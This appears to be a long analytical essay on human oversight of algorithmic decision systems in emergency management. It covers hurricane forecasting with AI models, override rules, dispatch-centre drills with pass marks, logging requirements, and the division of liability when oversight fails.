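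Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, frequently to detain defendants recommended for release. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a Kentucky study in which judges were more likely to override a low-risk score if the defendant was Black. An override policy can therefore harm one group even if it improves the average outcome, so an organisation that checks its overrides should compare them across neighbourhoods and languages.

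Green thinks oversight rules also do harm, because they make officials comfortable adopting algorithms they would otherwise reject and shift the blame for failures from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After facial recognition led Detroit's police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

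He finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, where Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to protect defendants from the score's errors, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it must then be good enough to justify those changes. The same objection applies to a call centre that defends its dispatch software by saying that call-takers make the decision.

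Green wants to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review and approve the justification. Seattle's fire department, which introduced its call software without public disclosure, would have failed at both stages.

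Two defenses of oversight are compatible with most of Green's evidence. Sterz and colleagues ask under what conditions oversight is effective, which allows that much of it isn't. Gaube and colleagues say oversight must also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, so an overseer who spoils more outputs than they correct fails by this standard too.

Part of the dispute is about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. Gaube and colleagues also include organisation-level work, so they would count the review Green proposes as oversight. Green also doesn't want to remove people and let algorithms run alone.

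Checking a path already drawn through a maze, or a camera alert with a box around the smoke, takes less skill than searching for the path or the smoke. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, because the overseer has to assess a system that predicts better than they do. That is true of a score with no visible evidence, but not of the maze or the smoke alert.

*Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seemed better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm did not have. The sample is small, but it suggests that some people use overrides better than others. Few agencies could act on this, because they would need to know each person's record. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) offers a more workable rule, which is to reserve overrides for errors in the data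 and for unusual facts that make the algorithm unreliable in that case.

Green proposes sorting decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should mostly decide, and too much human involvement could make things worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide, using the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions. Under this scheme, predicting a hurricane's path would be left mostly to the algorithm, while people would decide whether to order an evacuation.

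### Hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasters get an unusually clear test of their judgement, because they publish a forecast every six hours and find out within five days how far off it was. The US National Hurricane Center predicts a storm's track (the position of its centre) and intensity (its maximum wind speed). Its forecasters began using AI models in June 2025. The best known comes from Google DeepMind and learns patterns from past weather, whereas traditional models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere.

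The forecasters can consult DeepMind's model before they issue the official forecast, so comparing their forecast with the model's is a comparison between people who have the AI's advice and the AI alone.

In 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts and DeepMind's model were close in accuracy. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) puts the average error of the official forecasts at 20 nautical miles (37 km) 12 hours ahead and 162 nautical miles (300 km) five days ahead. DeepMind's model was slightly better up to three days ahead, and the official forecasts beat nearly every other model. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did best from two to five days ahead. These results are hard to reconcile with the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, which describes the official forecast as more skilful than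 any individual model.

The gap widened in 2026. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's five-day track errors up to 6 September were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. A 30% reduction in 2025's average Atlantic error would be about 90 km of coastline. The figures are preliminary, but Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported that the model was still ahead in mid-October.

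Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. Conventional models had at first forecast that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted the Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Three days ahead, it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. A forecaster who had overruled it because the conventional models disagreed would have warned Louisiana instead of Florida.

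Forecasters still contribute in three ways that track error does not capture.

In 2025 official forecasters were better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly. In 2026 DeepMind's model matched but did not beat the official intensity forecasts. A European AI model excelled at predicting storm tracks in 2025 but showed "no skill whatsoever" on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). An overseer therefore needs a separate record of a model's accuracy for each kind of output, since it can be reliable on one and unreliable on another. However, the best intensity forecasts of the 2026 season up to 6 September came from a program rather than from human forecasters. The program, HCCA, blends several models and corrects their usual biases.

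Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's present structure (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). If an aircraft finds the storm's center well away from where the model placed it, the forecaster has a good reason to depart from the model.

Forecasters move the official track gradually because models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and a county can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its track jumped around before it settled on an eastward shift, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center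 who compiled the season's figures, thought the official forecast had converged on the right track sooner.

Forecasters who smooth a storm's track accept a larger average error to give people a forecast they can act on, without claiming to know better than the model where the storm will go. This is a legitimate reason to override the model, but forecasters shouldn't assume that it justifies the added error, however large. To test this, the center could replay past storms and compare the evacuation orders that the raw and smoothed tracks would each have prompted.

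Opacity makes these decisions harder. Hogsett says research is under way to help forecasters understand why an AI model produced a particular answer. Until it succeeds, a forecaster who sees the track jump 100 km can't tell from the model whether the jump reflects a real change in the winds. But the model can generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm, and their spread gives the forecaster some help. A jump within the previous run's spread may well be noise, while one far outside it deserves attention.

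When an opaque model has a better record than its overseer, disagreement alone is a poor reason to override it. A forecaster who thinks a storm "looks like" it will turn west will usually be wrong if the model disagrees. An override is easier to justify when the overseer knows facts the model lacks, when the model has a poor record on that kind of output, or when the decision serves a purpose other than accuracy. A duty officer could apply the same rule to a flood model by writing down which of these reasons applies before overriding it. The officer would learn more slowly than the forecasters whether the overrides helped, because a town may flood once in a decade, while the forecasters' center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 alone.

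### Decisions with no measurable right answer

The override condition depends on someone eventually being able to tell which decisions were right, which is impossible for some of the hardest decisions in a disaster. Suppose a rescue boat can reach only one of two houses before they flood. One holds a child with a 90% chance of surviving if the boat comes, and the other holds four people in their eighties, each with a 30% chance. On average, sending the boat to the four would save more people (1.2 against 0.9), but sending it to the child would save far more years of life. Software that ranks the houses has to use one of these measures or another, and no later observation will show that it used the wrong one.

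When a decision has no correct answer to compare with, researchers can still measure how much the software influences people. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) proposes a measure called algorithmic sensitivity for such decisions, including university admissions. A rescue service could use it to find out whether commanders' priorities shift towards the software's ranking, but not whether they should.

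SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) argues that people should keep making decisions that involve conflicting values. AI can collect and analyse information, but these values are abstract and hard to formalise, and software can't take part in the democratic deliberation through which a society settles such conflicts. SAPEA also doubts that AI has a mandate to make or even support these decisions. It warns that people who routinely hand hard choices to language models may lose practice in making them.

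SAPEA borrows the idea of a moral operational design domain. Engineers already define the conditions in which a system can work, and the moral version also limits what the system should do. For example, a tool might be technically able to rank trapped people but not permitted to. SAPEA also says that only people should build trust between agencies and make decisions that depend heavily on local culture. It found no evidence on how much human control different crisis tasks need, so it bases its boundary more on argument than on experiments.

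*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Gerald Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent counterexample. Its system split disaster assessment into five steps. At each step, one AI model scored the options, and a second either chose one or requested more data. The system was 38.93% more accurate than human operators with experience of disasters as victims, volunteers or stakeholders. Gerald Dcruz and colleagues take this as evidence that structure can make autonomous decisions in disasters more reliable.

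The steps, however, were questions such as whether a tweet was informative and how badly a building in a photograph was damaged. Each question had a label that counted as the right answer, though the researchers acknowledge that some labels were unreliable. The people also worked without the first model's scores. The result is a good reason to let software sort thousands of images after an earthquake, and SAPEA agrees that AI does well at tasks like that, but the result doesn't help decide whom to rescue first.

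The better argument for structure is consistency. A commander who decides by instinct at four in the morning may favour the people who shout loudest, and two commanders may treat identical families differently. Green describes this as an old dilemma in public services, where fixed rules treat people equally and discretion lets officials respond to the particular case. A community could settle part of it in advance by debating in public whether to count lives, years of life or something else. Software could then apply the agreed rule to its estimates of who is likely to survive. People would have made the moral choice, and the commander could still depart from the rule in circumstances it did not cover, such as when a trapped nurse could treat the others.

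This wouldn't satisfy everyone who shares SAPEA's concern. Some values can't be expressed as a formula, and a rule that looked fair in a meeting may seem monstrous when applied to an actual house. But if the commander decides instead, the choice still depends on someone's values, and the public has less chance to examine them.

SAPEA's other main reservation is about unprecedented crises. A model trained on past events has no examples of a new kind of disaster, and SAPEA thinks AI lacks the flexibility to recognise that people have misunderstood the problem and need to redefine it. If a flood bursts a chemical tank, a model built to predict water depth will keep predicting depth, even though the main danger is now contamination. A duty officer who smells solvent can start treating the flood as a chemical hazard.

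Novelty alone is a weaker reason to prefer the officer's forecast, because people have no experience of an unprecedented event either. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was one of three storms that year in the strongest category, and weak steering winds made its track very hard to predict. Slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, show that the official track forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. They also show that DeepMind's model did as well as the forecasters or slightly better over the whole storm. Google DeepMind (2026) also credits the model with helping forecasters predict the storm's rapid strengthening. Melissa was extreme but still a hurricane, so a model trained on past weather had learned relevant patterns. An agency should worry more when a hazard differs in kind from anything in the training data than when it is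 merely larger, although the two may be hard to tell apart for a flood that overtops every bank.

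## How oversight is tested, recorded and assigned

An organisation can have a sensible rule on when to override a model but nobody on shift who could apply it. The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system, but an inspector usually finds only a name on a rota and a signed training record. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, considers such records a poor proxy for the ability to override, which cannot be seen in the output and declines when the system performs well. He cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though a check of their qualifications would probably have found nothing wrong.

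### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test human oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseer knows about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick both boxes even if none of its staff had ever pressed the button. In the second, overseers monitor the system for a set period and are scored on how many errors they notice and correctly override. This requires people trained in running experiments, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

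Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. A dispatch centre should run the test even when the result is clear, because a checklist can't detect staff who follow the software out of habit. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement after an accident as the best possible one. Setting the pass marks before the test makes that defence harder.

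Emergency services seem to do little testing of this kind. SAPEA compared the AI Act's requirements with the tools that crisis organisations use or are trying out, such as damage assessment from satellite images and evacuation planning. It found that human review is "not consistently implemented or tested under stress", and that the tools lack continuous risk assessment and monitoring after deployment. SAPEA presents this as a general judgement and doesn't count the tools. It also found no evidence yet on how much human control each use needs, so a service has no proven arrangement to copy and has to test its own.

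### A drill for a dispatch centre

Suppose a centre with 50 call-takers uses a cardiac-arrest classifier like Copenhagen's. It selects 1,000 past calls whose outcomes it knows, including 200 that the software got wrong, and sets these pass marks:

| Calls in the drill | Number | Pass mark | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests the software missed | 100 | Staff recognise at least 87 | They catch more than 80% |
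| False alerts | 100 | Staff override at least 59 | They override more than half |
| Correct alerts | 100 | Staff follow at least 96 | They follow more than 90% |
| Ordinary calls without an alert | 700 | Staff send a full response to at most 7 | They do so on fewer than 2% |

A centre whose true rate was exactly at one of the limits in the last column would have less than a 5% chance of reaching the corresponding pass mark. The limits are illustrative, and a medical director would have to justify them by the harm each mistake does, as with the override condition.

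Actors play the callers so that call-takers can ask their own questions, and the screen shows what the software displayed on the original call. During half the calls, other callers are waiting in a queue. An override that comes too late to help counts as a miss. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) proposes an automated check against the AI Act that similarly reports a gap unless people can disregard, override and reverse an output within the operational response time.

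Each call-taker handles 20 calls with the software and 20 without it, which takes under three hours at four minutes a call. Each call is used once with the software and once without it, for different call-takers. Half of the call-takers start with the software and lose it midway without warning, to rehearse a shutdown. The supervisor has two minutes to notice the failure, announce the manual procedure and confirm that everyone has switched to it.

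The calls without the software also provide a baseline. If staff recognise 90 of the 100 arrests the software missed when they work without it, but only 70 when they work with it, they are relying on the absence of an alert, as the breast-screening readers did. If they recognise 60 either way, the callers probably gave them too little information, and more training about automation bias won't help. A difference of five could easily be due to chance.

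*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives another reason to test people without the software. It simulates organisations that decide how much human practice to pay for. With a very good automated checker, the organisation detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when the checker first failed, because the organisation had stopped paying for practice. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how good error detection with the software on can hide poor detection without it.

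Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors where natural ones are too rare, and note that the result applies only to the kinds of error planted. The drill should therefore use mistakes this software has made. Copenhagen's software missed about 166 cardiac arrests during the trial, more than enough for the first row of the table. After the software is retrained, the centre would have to run its recorded calls through the new model to find the ones it gets wrong.

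The drill should also measure what people do rather than what they think of the output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's scores for teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, slightly more than the 17% where it was right. A call-taker in a dispatch centre could likewise doubt the software but still send the response it suggests, which would leave any error uncorrected.

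A smaller drill would be cheaper but tell the centre much less. Suppose it plants 30 errors and staff catch 27 of them:

| Result | Share caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

If staff catch 27 of 30 errors in a test, they might still be missing anywhere from one error in fifty to one in four. The review could be cutting the model's errors less than fourfold, so the centre couldn't claim the tenfold reduction that engineers often credit to an operator. A centre that catches 80% of errors in the long run would still score 27 or more about one time in eight. Raising the pass mark to 28 would reduce its chance of passing to below one in twenty, but a centre that catches 90% would then fail more than half the time. If the test used 100 errors and a pass mark of 87, the 90% centre would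 pass 88% of the time.

These calculations assume that the results are independent, and a few weak call-takers or very similar recordings would make them less certain. Each person gets only two missed arrests with the software on, so the drill assesses the centre, not individuals. Participants see four alerts in 20 calls, whereas Copenhagen's call-takers saw two or three a month, so they will probably be more attentive than on an ordinary night. Unannounced test calls during real shifts would be more realistic, but they could delay a real caller.

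Staff need practice between drills. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the rules for American nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. A dispatch centre could require call-takers to handle a minimum number of calls without the software each quarter. This could harm patients if the software helps call-takers, although it made no significant difference in Copenhagen.

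A plan to retrain people after the software fails is not enough. In an example from Gan and Gan, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay above the minimum skill level until then, they would have to start 37% above it.

### What a log must contain

A dispatch log with 10,000 approvals and no overrides could come from a model that made no errors or from reviewers who approved its decisions without reading them. The AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction.

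Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an investigator can use a record to establish that a human was able to intervene only if it shows whether the person had the authority to intervene at that moment and enough time to use it. A list of only actions and times doesn't show either, even if it is protected against tampering. Janssen supports this with a logical argument and has planned an experiment with expert panels, but he has not reported results. He also accepts that a record with all the right fields can be incomplete or false.

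Suppose a patient dies and the log contains one line, "02:14:09, alert dismissed, user 31". To judge whether user 31 could have done better, an investigator would need much more:

| Record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| Model version, input and output | What the software produced, and whether it does so again |
| Contents of the screen | Whether another window covered the alert |
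| Permissions in force | Whether user 31 could send a physician without asking |
| Calls open and waiting | Whether user 31 had time to check |
| Latest time for a useful override | Whether 02:14:09 was already too late |
| Decision, changes and reason | What user 31 did about the alert |
| Findings of the ambulance crew | Whether the alert was right |

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running AI agents in which the record of a human decision includes the person's identity and authority, the information they had, what they decided and when, and any changes they made. The design also treats the absence of a human as a failure that the system must handle. If nobody responds within a time limit, the decision passes to another approver, or the system switches to a safe fallback or halts. A dispatch log should therefore record when nobody responded and who received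 the case next.

A log that contains only alerts has no entry for a cardiac arrest the software missed. The emergency call centre has to store the probability of cardiac arrest that the software calculated for every call, and record when the software was down. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the software missed an arrest or the server had failed.

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for seasonal hazards. A flood agency could delete January's records in July, before anyone compared them with the next winter's. Keeping them for two full seasons would allow that comparison, but emergency calls contain medical details, and longer storage exposes more people if the records leak. Detailed logs can also change how staff behave. A call-taker who knows that managers time every pause may click through an alert quickly to look decisive.

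### Three layers during a flood season

Gaube and colleagues describe real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of the model and the organisation, and a compliance layer in which people enforce legal and contractual duties.

Suppose engineers finish a new embankment upstream of a town in October. Floodwater now reaches the town faster and rises higher than it did in the model's training data. The model starts to underestimate flood peaks by an average of 15 cm, and by February the average error has grown to 40 cm.

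One night, the duty officer sees that the river has risen above the predicted peak and is still rising, so the officer overrides the forecast and sends sandbags to the lowest streets. This real-time oversight may protect the town that night. But the model's errors have always varied by about 20 cm either way, so the officer has little reason to suspect a lasting fault. Unless the officer reports the error, the next shift will start with the same forecast and no warning that it was wrong.

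A hydrologist responsible for systemic oversight compares every forecast with the measured peak. With that much ordinary variation, it takes about seven peaks to clearly distinguish an average error of 15 cm from chance, and the river may have only four or five in a winter, so the hydrologist can't rely on the statistics alone. News of the embankment is a reason to act at once, for instance by telling duty officers to add a safety margin while the developers recalibrate the model. SAPEA says that changing conditions require frequent recalibration, and that a system that works in one river basin may fail in another.

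The compliance officer checks whether the weekly comparisons took place, whether the hydrologist told the provider about the errors, and whether the provider responded. If the provider has ignored the warnings since December, the compliance officer can enforce the contract or have the agency suspend the model. Compliance officers are usually the last to learn of a fault, but they may be the only people who can compel a company to fix it.

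The arrangement fails if each person assumes that another is dealing with the problem. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. The flood agency should name the person who receives the duty officer's report and set a deadline for a reply.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to a failure who takes the blame for it, despite having had little control over what happened. The term reverses the idea of a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it, and the faulty system can then stay in use.

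*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) groups failures of human oversight into five categories: the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as bad laws. The paper applies these categories to the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, where a conventional alarm depended on people in much the same way.

The alarm did not give the fire's exact location. The employee who received it was working alone on his third day in the job. French fire alarms don't notify the fire brigade automatically, so he had to phone a guard to check the attic. The climb took six minutes, and the guard went to the wrong attic. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade and couldn't reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade. The employee and the guard made mistakes, but other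 people had chosen the alarm message, the training and a procedure that used up the time margin.

The Tempe crash is less clear-cut. Chiodo and colleagues report that the operator bore all the criminal liability, although Uber had failed to act on safety flaws. (Uber settled with the victim's family.) The operator was not simply a scapegoat, because an attentive one would probably have had time to brake. But the court case largely left out Uber's own choices, such as putting one person in each car.

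Chiodo and colleagues want the law to encourage designs in which a person and the AI exchange information repeatedly, instead of the person only approving or stopping the result. The person would have more influence and more chances to notice a fault. But the exchange takes time, which a call-taker may not have, and Chiodo and colleagues argue that such designs unavoidably make it harder to work out who caused a failure. "Unavoidably" seems too strong for a simple classifier, because an investigator with a complete log could rerun the call with one answer changed and see whether the alert still appeared. This test would be much harder with a conversational assistant that can respond differently each time.

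They also suggest that courts could draw on British asbestos cases, in which nobody could prove which of several employers had caused a worker's cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A court could use the same approach in a dispatch case to divide the damages between the provider, the centre and perhaps the call-taker. However, the victim would lose part of the compensation if one of them couldn't pay. Parliament soon changed the rule for that cancer so that victims could recover the full amount from any liable employer.

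The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue producers. According to Bauer, courts will be able to presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. That helps people harmed by an opaque model, although the producer can try to rebut the presumption. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Wilson and colleagues criticise that proposal for excluding systems in which a human played a role, because the exclusion gave companies a reason to claim human involvement.

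Bauer proposes a contract under which the provider would pay the client a set sum if the human fallback failed, giving the provider a reason to keep the fallback working. If the client could prove only half of the failures, the sum would have to be at least twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. Some courts won't enforce payments above the actual loss, and the provider may not have the money. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to enforce a larger sum. The money would also go to the dispatch centre, not to the patient's family.

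SAPEA recommends that agencies set the rules for decisions before a crisis, including the thresholds for action. A duty officer who followed an agreed evacuation threshold could then show that the decision was reasonable even if the flood never came. But an officer who departs from the threshold for a good reason has less protection, so the rules need to cover when officers may depart from them and what they should write down.

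Drills would also make it easier to assign blame fairly. If a centre's staff catch only 60% of the software's missed arrests in drills, managers can't reasonably blame a call-taker for failing to catch one while leaving the system unchanged. But the same result could be evidence against the centre in court, which gives managers a reason not to run drills. Regulators could remove that reason by requiring drills and treating a missing result as a failed one.
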